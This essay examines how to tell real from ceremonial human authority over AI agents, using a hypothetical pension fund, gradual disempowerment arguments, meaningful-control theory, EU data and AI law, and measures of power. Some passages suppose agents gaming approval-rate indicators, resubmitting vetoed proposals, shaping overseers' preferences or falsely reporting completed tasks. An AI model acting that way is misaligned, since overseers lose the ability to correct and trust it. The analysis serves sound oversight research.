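# Telling Genuine Human Authority over AI Agents from Ceremonial Authority

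## Formal authority, real authority and ceremony

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment system, without a human command for each step. Organisations that use such agents often put a person or a board in charge of them, with the power to instruct the agents, approve or veto their proposals, and dismiss them. Holding these powers does not guarantee that people decide what happens, since a manager can sign every order that leaves the office without having chosen any of them.

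Herbert Simon defined authority in 1951 as the right to select the actions of part or all of an organisation. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision and what follows from it. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects that the divisions send up. Much of the control is therefore near the bottom of the chain, even though the right to decide is at the top.

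Aghion and Tirole attribute this to differences in information. A superior who could reverse any decision will still hold back when the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same thing, because a badly informed correction may well make matters worse. (Economists call the subordinate the "agent", a usage that has nothing to do with AI.) Aghion and Tirole trace the idea to Max Weber, the sociologist of bureaucracy, who noticed that officials may exert substantial control over the machinery they work with even though they own none of it. If rubber-stamping can be sensible, conscientious people can lose control as thoroughly as lazy ones.

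Ceremonial authority is formal authority whose holder has little or no real authority. It comes in degrees and can vary from one decision to another. A president, for example, may control the choice of foreign minister but have no influence on who gets a fishing licence.

In any arrangement, who has the right to decide and who actually controls the decision are separate questions. A statute, contract or company charter establishes who has the right. Determining who has control requires looking at how decisions are made and what would have happened if someone had objected, because no document can establish it. With AI agents, the right to decide is seldom in doubt because some person or organisation holds it, so control is what needs investigating.

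### Bagehot's monarch

The British monarchy is the classic case of formal authority being separate from real authority. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot complained that books described a government nobody could observe, in which Crown, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power and nothing happened without the assent of all three. He instead divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and "efficient" parts, by which it in fact works and rules. He placed the Queen among the dignified parts and the Cabinet among the efficient ones.

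Bagehot rejected the older theory that the Queen could veto legislation. If both Houses sent up her own death warrant, he said, she would have to sign it. He thought the monarch had only the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He did not consider these rights trivial, because a shrewd king with a long reign behind him would remember what ministers had forgotten and might well persuade them. But a minister could hear the warning and go ahead anyway. Someone with ceremonial authority can therefore still have some influence, and people who comment on AI agents' plans and are sometimes heeded could be in roughly the same position as that Queen.

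Bagehot also explained why such a shift is hard to see. A constitution can go on for ages in "connected outward sameness, but hidden inner change", while each generation repeats maxims that were true of its fathers' government. He compared it to an old man who still dresses in the fashion of his youth. The monarchy was even a useful disguise, because it let the real rulers change without most people noticing. He also thought a constitution has to gain authority before it can use any, and that ceremony wins the loyalty that the working parts then use. In the same way, people might accept the decisions of AI agents because a board of humans had signed off on them.

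The comparison is limited because an AI agent answers to no electorate. The Crown's power went to ministers whom the House of Commons could remove, so the public gained by the change. If the humans who hold the right to decide lose control, it might not pass to any other humans.

### The argument from gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to a whole society without any AI system rebelling or seizing anything.

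They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. Two mechanisms keep these systems serving people. The explicit one is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The implicit one, which on their account matters more, is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Wages have made up about 60% of the national income of the United States for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. This dependence has worked as a safeguard that nobody designed, and people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

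AI could remove the need for people. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that lets AI systems decide faster, and states face similar pressure from rival states. As AI takes over the work, people lose the leverage that came with being needed. Their explicit controls also weaken, since a strike has little force against an employer who can readily replace the strikers. The loss of human influence in one system then spreads to others. For example, companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point at which people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to secure their own survival.

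Formal controls may remain in place while people lose real authority. People might go on owning capital and drawing income from it while having less and less influence over the economy. Elections might continue, but politicians who nominally make the decisions might turn to AI systems to learn which laws to pass, how to word them, and what the existing law is. Each of these AI systems may follow its instructions exactly even as the economy and government as a whole drift out of human control.

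The best historical support comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and depend comparatively little on taxing their citizens. Their governments tend to be less responsive to those citizens. This supports the claim that dependence matters, but it falls well short of establishing the conclusion. Rentier states still need human officials and police, and the comparison concerns how much a government must please its people, not whether its leaders control its decisions. There is no precedent for the last stage of the argument, in which machines settle the outcomes while humans hold the offices. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a national security perspective in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also by forecasting from incentives. They expect control to pass through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves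 time or money, until the dependence is too hard to undo.

A serious objection is that formal rights do not so easily become ceremonial, because people who hold votes and shares can use them and have every reason to do so once things go badly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked how the shareholders were supposed to have lost their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning office by promising to end a policy that was starving the voters. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, handing decisions to them might increase people's effective control, much as a good lawyer increases a client's. It also argues that society could deal with the problems as they emerged. It guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as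 likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The history of the Crown gives this objection some support. English kings with real power tended to notice when others tried to take it, and they did not lose it through gradual drift. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was executed in 1649, and James II lost the throne in the revolution of 1688.

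In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors answered a related challenge by arguing that giving everyone a perfectly loyal AI representative would not guarantee a good result for all. Rival states with brilliant AI diplomats, for example, might still fail to end an arms race, because each side would also use its cleverness to make commitments and threats that block a settlement. The co-author was unsure of this and said it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, which nobody knows. The challenge seems to defeat any claim that quiet disempowerment is the likely default. But it does not refute the more modest point that surviving votes, shares and signatures are poor evidence that people are in control, since they would look the same if people were not.

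It also doesn't treat delegation itself as a problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate a great deal may still have effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that adds to human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence. This question is more tractable for a single institution than for a civilisation, because an investigator can examine the institution's decisions one by one.

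### A pension fund with five trustees

A hypothetical public pension fund has five trustees, who each give it 10 hours a week, or 50 hours in total. AI agents run the fund day to day and make 2,000 decisions a week. These include trades, such as selling a block of government bonds; benefit rulings, such as whether a former bus driver qualifies for early retirement because of ill health; and contracts with the firms that manage the fund's buildings or print its letters.

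Every one of these decisions goes to the trustees, who may veto any of them. In a week they approve 1,990 and refuse 10, an approval rate of 99.5%. Before they vote, they read briefings written by the same model that powers the agents.

By law the trustees decide. No money moves against their will, and they refuse about 500 proposals a year. But everything they know about a proposal comes from the system that made it. Neither their power to refuse nor their reliance on the system settles who controls the fund.

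### Three questions for each criterion

Deciding whether human authority over AI agents is real or ceremonial requires criteria, which are conditions that someone proposes as part of what makes authority real. Four candidates are that outcomes depend on what the humans choose, their veto works, they understand what they approve, and they have time to review it. The other four are that the humans get some of their information from sources other than the agents, they control the means as well as the ends, the agents have not shaped their preferences, and they could replace the agents. An indicator is something observable, such as the approval rate at the fund, that people take as evidence that a criterion is met.

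A criterion for real authority can be too weak or too strict. Requiring only the legal power to refuse a bill would be too weak, because Queen Victoria had that power on paper and it gave her no control over legislation. If the criterion instead required reading every document in full, it would be too strict, since no minister would ever have met it. We can test the criterion by applying it to hard cases where the answer is fairly clear on other grounds and checking whether it gives that answer.

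Real authority is hard to measure. The fund's records show how often the trustees approved trades, but someone would have to run a test to learn what would have happened if they had refused a particular one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures for whole societies, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, the amount of AI spending that nobody supervises, and the complexity of legislation as a rough proxy for whether humans can follow it. They concede that many societal systems have no outside reference point to measure against. The first measure also doesn't capture whether anyone could have changed a decision, so a board that delegated willingly and could take everything back tomorrow would get the same score as a board that had lost control.

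Evidence of real authority that is reliable when nobody has a stake in it may become unreliable once a licence or a reputation depends on it, because people then have a reason to fake it. Suppose a regulator says that an approval rate of 99.5% is suspicious. The trustees could refuse another thirty printing contracts a week, which would lower the rate to 98% without changing anything important about how the fund is run. Or the agents could add thirty unnecessary proposals for the trustees to reject.

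## What philosophers, regulators and courts already require of human control

Philosophers have already listed what a person needs in order to control autonomous weapons. Researchers have done the same for tools such as software that reads medical scans, and lawmakers and judges for automated credit scoring and dismissals. The lists overlap a good deal but had different purposes. Some were meant to establish who is responsible when a machine does harm, others to reduce accidents, and those in data protection law to give rights to the person affected by a decision. Hardly any were meant to determine whether the people in charge really decide.

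### Tracking and tracing

Much of the philosophy starts from the phrase "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, though it still has no universally accepted definition.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a detailed account of what such control requires. It argues that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks control, and so does someone who can act on the system but doesn't know what it can do. The account draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to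 it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process.

Their first condition is tracking. Roughly, a system tracks a human reason if, across a reasonable range of circumstances, it acts on that reason when the reason is present and would act differently if the reason were absent. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, seemingly perfectly. It was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

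Correct results are therefore weak evidence of tracking. The pension fund's agents might make trades that the trustees like for a year only because the market happens to reward what the trustees favour. The agents track the trustees' reasons only if they would also adopt a less profitable policy, such as holding cash for a wave of retirements, when the trustees had good grounds for it.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but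 overestimate the weapon. At the fund, the developer's engineers might know that the model misreads certain medical reports, and the trustees might know that they would have to answer for a wrong benefit ruling. Tracing would still fail if neither group knew both things.

Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but chose to drink. Likewise, trustees who can no longer follow what the agents do may still be responsible for taking on the agents without checking whether they would be able to follow them.

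This account doesn't settle who has real authority, because it doesn't say which humans must be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons, so long as it tracks the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or legislator. The fund's agents could then meet the standard by following the wishes of the company that built them, with one of its engineers supplying the required understanding, while the five trustees controlled nothing. The trustees' reasons do seem to be the relevant ones, but that is because the law puts them in charge, not because the theory picks them out.

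Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises a related worry. On some ethical theories, reasons for action apply to everyone alike. Anybody has a reason not to cheat a pensioner, so responding to that reason doesn't put an agent under any particular person's control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that the relevant reasons come from roles. A trustee has duties to the fund's members that a passer-by doesn't have, even if both have some general reason to care about those members. This settles whose reasons the agents ought to track, but not whether the trustees could change what the agents do.

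A different objection is that reasons often fail to pick out a single action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it creates difficulties for both tracking and tracing. Suppose the trustees' reasons would support buying either safe bonds, which suit members close to retirement, or shares, which suit younger ones. An agent that buys either one has responded to those reasons, so it satisfies tracking as usually stated, even though the agent made the choice between them.

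Work by Baum and colleagues suggests a reply. They expect a person's instructions to leave some choices open, and they want that person to review how the agent resolved them, then record a preference or admit to being unsure. This would turn some of those choices into human ones, but only after the fact and only if somebody notices the choice. Agents will already have set a policy if they resolve the same choice the same way hundreds of times before anyone looks.

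### What an overseer needs

A second group of lists concerns the overseer's position. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions: causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two are easy to forget. An exhausted reviewer may see an error, have the power to correct it and still let it through. A reviewer who mainly wants to clear the queue may never look for errors.

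*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this list and divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and that some action is feasible in the circumstances. Using a stop button might not be feasible, even if the button works, when it would halt every pension payment in the country.

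Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case exposed a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the oversight to the other. A board of five could have the same problem. The template can therefore reveal flaws in a design, but the exercise didn't test whether organisations that use it oversee their systems better.

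They also define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is different from real authority. An automatic filter that blocked every dangerous trade could greatly reduce harm while leaving the trustees with no say, and trustees with complete control of the fund could still make terrible investments. An institution may well want both safety and control, but it needs separate evidence for each.

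### Setting the terms in advance

People who write about autonomous weapons have disagreed for years over whether control requires a human decision about each action. Peter Asaro and others insist that an operator must make a decision shortly before each attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following proper procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that present procedures ensure commanders understand what they are deploying.

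Baum and colleagues address human control of AI agents, which take many small actions, most of them harmless individually. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing the overall pattern may come too late. They propose that the person in charge, the "principal", should also exercise control beforehand by writing a set of instructions called a "normative agenda". It sets out what the agent is to pursue, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The principal then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

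Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The research leader cares about mentoring and would have objected, but no single refusal would have alerted her. An instruction to protect time for students would have helped, even though a veto over each refusal might not have.

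This works only if the instructions can be stated as reasons that allow exceptions, people can check the agent's conduct against them, and revisions take effect reliably and soon enough. The proposal is attractive for the fund because five part-time trustees could plausibly write and revise instructions, even if they could not judge 2,000 decisions a week.

Baum and colleagues admit that documented instructions and regular inspections could themselves become theatre and change nothing. They say their conditions make this pretence easier to detect but don't prevent it. Detection also depends on accurate records, and they cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. They think current systems probably don't meet the conditions in any demanding sense, and that high-risk deployments should wait until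 they do. Their account is also limited to a single human principal, so it doesn't cover institutions or groups who share oversight, such as a board of trustees.

### Data protection law and the token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

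Having an employee click "approve" is an obvious way around the rule, and the EU's data protection authorities anticipated it in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result doesn't count as human oversight. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The fund's trustees have the authority, since they can refuse anything, but they would find it harder to show competence and influence.

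A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The bank had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the outcome depended heavily on the score.

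The judges didn't specify in the ruling how strong the influence has to be. The case also involved two separate companies, and the judges worried that an applicant would be unable to get an explanation from either. It is less clear whether their reasoning extends to a recommendation made and used within one organisation, like those of the fund's agents.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023, brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber needed to demonstrate what its reviewers had contributed, beyond showing that it had reviewers.

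The United Kingdom has a similar test in statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. These provisions have been in force since February 2026. The Act also permits solely automated decisions more widely than before, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention, so the absence of meaningful human involvement now often triggers those safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, had already described what reviewers should do in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, last substantially revised in 2023. They should weigh and interpret the machine's recommendation,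 consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

Several US states are introducing requirements for human review of government AI. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the US debate covers only whether an official can technically intervene, and should also cover whether the official's working conditions permit real scrutiny.

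Data protection law covers only part of what the fund does. A bus driver could invoke it over a ruling on their early retirement, because the ruling affects an identifiable person. A sale of government bonds usually does not affect an identifiable person, even when much depends on the sale and the trustees had little to do with it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal list of requirements for human control. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets essential public benefits. The fund's benefit rulings might qualify, but its bond trades would not.

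The first paragraph requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers build some of these measures into the system and leave others for the organisation that uses it.

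The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
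- (e) intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is the only paragraph of the article that requires human action before a result can be used. The others require only that overseers be able to act, so a system could comply fully even if its overseers never stopped anything. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

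These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Baum and colleagues argue that setting terms in advance is compatible with Article 14, but they leave open whether deploying agents without meeting their conditions would violate it.

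### The moral crumple zone

All these rules put a human near the decision, and that human may be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

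One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and the valve was stuck open. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the test driver but not the company.

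The test driver was watching a video on her phone, so she was not blameless. But Kozlovski points out that designating a safety driver as responsible isn't enough to satisfy the tracing condition. The person needs suitable training, and the system has to make it feasible to act on the responsibility. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make it a separate condition that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control.

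Baum and colleagues hold the principal answerable for harm even when she did nothing wrong, but they distinguish being answerable from being blamed. She owes an explanation because she had the chance to take precautions, and her explanation may be a good one. Newspapers and prosecutors may not respect that distinction, and she could then become a crumple zone, taking the blame for harm that wasn't her fault.

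Elish's idea also suggests why an organisation might want to keep a powerless human. If the fund's agents wrongly cut off a thousand pensions, the developer could blame the trustees by pointing to their five signatures. Being blamed is therefore poor evidence that the trustees had control.

### Where the lists agree and what they omit

Nearly all the lists require some power to change the result and some understanding of the system, but they contain much less about who chooses the questions. Baum and colleagues come closest to covering this, since their principal decides what the agent must refer upwards, but the agent could still choose which options to present. A reviewer at the fund could satisfy the 2018 guidelines on every proposal she saw without ever learning about the investments the agents had left out.

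The lists also take the humans' wishes as given. Fischer and Ravizza did not, since on their theory a choice that results from brainwashing isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this condition to machines by requiring that some human understand the system, but they leave out the possibility that the system has shaped what that human wants. Clause (b) of Article 14 addresses excessive trust, but the agents' briefings could still shape the wishes of a trustee who is alert to every error in them.

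The lists also all omit whether the institution could manage without its agents. Clause (d) lets an overseer decide not to use a system in a particular situation, but that option is little help if nobody at the fund still knows how to calculate a pension.

| Condition | Philosophers and researchers | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes depend on human choices | Tracking, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The 2018 guidelines and the Uber ruling, which look for actual influence |
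| Power to stop or change a decision | Sterz and colleagues; Gaube and colleagues | The 2018 guidelines; Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| Understanding | Tracing; epistemic access in Sterz and colleagues | "Competence" in the 2018 guidelines; Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Time to review | Gaube and colleagues, as a feature of the organisation | Not stated separately |
| Independent information | Partly: Gaube and colleagues mention checks against external benchmarks | Partly: the 2018 guidelines call for all relevant data, but not for a separate source |
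| Control of means as well as ends | Baum and colleagues, through limits on what the agent may do | Only case by case, by overriding outputs |
| Control of the agenda | Mostly missing; Baum and colleagues cover what the agent must refer upwards | Missing |
| Uncaptured preferences | Missing | Missing; Article 14(4)(b) covers over-reliance only |
| Ability to replace the agents | Missing | Missing; Article 14(4)(d) covers particular situations only |

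## Whether outcomes depend on what the humans choose

When the pension fund's trustees approve a bond sale and the agents carry it out, the approval may have made no difference, because the agents might have sold the bonds anyway. Real authority seems to require counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the humans had chosen differently, the outcome would have changed to match their choice. To apply this criterion, an investigator has to specify whose choice matters, what they might have chosen instead, and which outcome counts. The claim that the trustees control bond sales is too vague to test, but an investigator could test whether the fund would still have owned these bonds on Friday if the trustees had refused to sell them on Monday.

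### Dahl's measure

The political scientist Robert Dahl quantified this idea in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on an American street corner and orders drivers to keep right has no power over them, even though they all comply. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they would have followed does have power over them.

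Dahl measures the amount of power as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the outcome if the person acts and p₂ is its probability if the person doesn't. In one of his examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98.

Suppose a certain kind of action at the fund goes ahead 98% of the time when the trustees approve it and 90% of the time when they refuse it. The second figure is so high because the agents revise and resubmit refused proposals until one passes. The trustees' power over these actions is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. Anyone who looked only at the approvals would see the agents carrying out the trustees' decisions 98% of the time and might conclude that the trustees were firmly in charge.

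Dahl also distinguishes between acting for a measure, acting against it and doing nothing. If the same actions go ahead 97% of the time when the trustees don't vote, approval raises the probability by only 0.01 and refusal lowers it by 0.07. These trustees have almost no power to make an action happen and only slightly more to prevent one.

### Luck and power

A harder case is a ruler who always wants what his minister wants. Every tax and treaty turns out as he wants, so the historical record looks like that of an absolute monarch. But the minister might ignore him the first time they disagreed.

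The political theorist Brian Barry gave the standard treatment of such cases in 1980. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains that Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying increases that probability. People have more power the more opposition they can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. The ruler with the agreeable minister has plenty of luck, but we can't tell from his record whether he also has power.

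*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) expresses Barry's idea as an equation for voting. The probability of getting the result you voted for equals the probability that your vote decided it plus the probability that you would have got it anyway. Suppose the five trustees decide by majority and each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. A trustee's vote is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. She gets the result she voted for 68.75% of the time, so 31.25% of the time she gets it by luck. If all five always voted alike, each would always get the result she voted for without ever being decisive, although the board as a whole might control everything. An investigator should therefore measure the board's power as well as each member's.

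The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to "systematic luck", which people have when the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists are his main example. He thinks an observer can distinguish the lucky from the powerful by what happens when someone challenges their interests, because only the powerful can respond. Lukes and Haglund object that when outcomes regularly match someone's interests, the match can't plausibly be due only to chance. They also argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing business, since a government's chances of re-election depend on how businesses behave.

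This is a good objection to treating everyone who gets their way without acting as merely lucky. The fund's agents might drop proposals they expect the trustees to refuse, which is one reason a high approval rate is ambiguous. But we can still distinguish power from luck by asking whether outcomes would follow a change in the trustees' wishes. Agents that were anticipating refusals would start dropping different proposals, whereas agents that merely happened to favour the same investments as the trustees would carry on as before.

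Dowding's own definition of power depends on whether people would still get what they want if everyone else's preferences changed, which suggests another test. An investigator could keep the trustees' instructions the same but give the agents a different aim, such as the highest possible return this quarter. If the trustees have power, they should still be able to get the cautious investments they asked for. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) similarly requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck".

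### Backups, dice and trivial decisions

Counterfactual dependence can also fail when the humans' choice caused the outcome. Suppose the trustees order the agents to sell some shares on Monday morning, and an automatic rule would have sold them that afternoon if the trustees had done nothing. Their order caused the sale, but the fund would have ended the day without the shares either way.

Whether the trustees have authority over the sale depends on who controls the automatic backup rule. If the trustees set up the rule last year and could switch it off, the sale depends on their choices taken together, even though it didn't depend on Monday's order. If the agents set up the rule and would restore it whenever somebody removed it, Monday's order was a formality. The investigator therefore has to vary combinations of choices, including the choice to remove the rule.

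Outcomes can also depend arbitrarily on what people choose. For example, agents might be so sensitive to wording that any change in the trustees' instructions produces a different set of investments, unrelated to what the new instructions ask for. If the trustees had asked for fewer shares, the fund might well have held more. The definition therefore requires the outcome to change in the direction chosen. Dahl's measure handles this case correctly as long as the outcome is "the fund holds fewer shares", because asking for fewer shares would not make that more likely.

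Dahl also allows for negative power. If he asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead, M is −1. Trustees whose agents always did the opposite of what they asked could learn to ask for the opposite of what they wanted, but no such adjustment would help trustees with the erratic agents.

Someone may also have full control of only the trivial matters. Suppose the trustees completely control 1,990 of the week's 2,000 decisions, such as which firm prints the letters, but have no influence over the 10 that determine how much of the fund is in shares. Their average M is 0.995. If those 10 decisions account for 95% of the money at stake, weighting by money reduces the average to 0.05, which is a much more accurate measure of their control.

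Money can't be the only weight, however. A ruling on a bus driver's early retirement moves very little of the fund's money but may matter more to him than anything else the fund does. Dahl thought no single scale could validly combine the type of response someone can produce, the number of people affected and the change in its probability. For example, he could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could get about half of the students who parked near his office to obey the time limit. He thought any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary unless the two relationships were in some sense comparable.

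It is therefore better to report dependence separately for each kind of decision. Dahl and two colleagues did this for 34 US senators by comparing each senator's votes with the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954. Senator Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but was nearly last on taxes and the economy, a difference that a single ranking would have hidden.

### Measuring how many outcomes people can reach

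Dahl's measure covers one outcome at a time, but AI researchers have proposed measures of how much of the future a person can influence. The best known is "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They defined it as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states of the world. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a line can carry. Here it is the most that someone could learn about which action the person took by looking at the result, if the person chose between actions in the way that makes this amount largest.

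A person with two buttons has an empowerment of 1 bit if each button always produces a different result, because anyone who sees the result knows which button the person pressed. Empowerment is 0 if both buttons always produce the same result, or if each produces a fair coin toss between the same two results. If actions go ahead 98% of the time when the trustees approve them and 90% of the time when they refuse, the trustees have an empowerment of about 0.02 bits.

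Empowerment measures how many results a person's actions can reliably produce, but not whether the person intended them. Two buttons with swapped labels still give a person 1 bit of empowerment, even if the person never finds out about the swap. As a channel capacity, empowerment also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a choice between two letterheads counts as much as a choice between a solvent fund and a bankrupt one.

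Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. For each one, they estimate the probability V that the person would reach it if she wanted it, given what she knows, how well she reasons and what others do. They raise each V to a power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2:

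W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + …)

Someone who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has a power of log₂ *k* bits, so two certain options give 1 bit, as with empowerment. Heitzig and Potham choose a ζ greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. Suppose someone chooses between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two different goals. She can reach each of the four goals with probability 1/2, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The person with swapped buttons also gets a low score, because she would press the wrong one.

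If the trustees want an action to go ahead, they succeed with probability 0.98, and if they want to stop it, they succeed with probability 0.10. With ζ = 1, the sum in the formula is 1.08, which is 1 plus Dahl's measure. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.9704, and W is about −0.04 bits. A board whose agents always went ahead, whatever it said, would have a W of 0. The trustees have a little influence but score slightly below a board with none, because the formula penalises uncertainty about the result. That may be sensible in an objective for AI systems, which is what Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to be, but it is a drawback for detecting small amounts of real authority.

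*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from axioms and also combines the power of many people. It gives extra weight to people with little power, so adding someone all-powerful to the group doesn't raise the total. In this version nobody's power can fall below 0, because each person always counts as having attained at least one possible goal. But the neutrality axiom makes a person's score depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, which rules out weighting by stakes except through the choice of which goals to include. The paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

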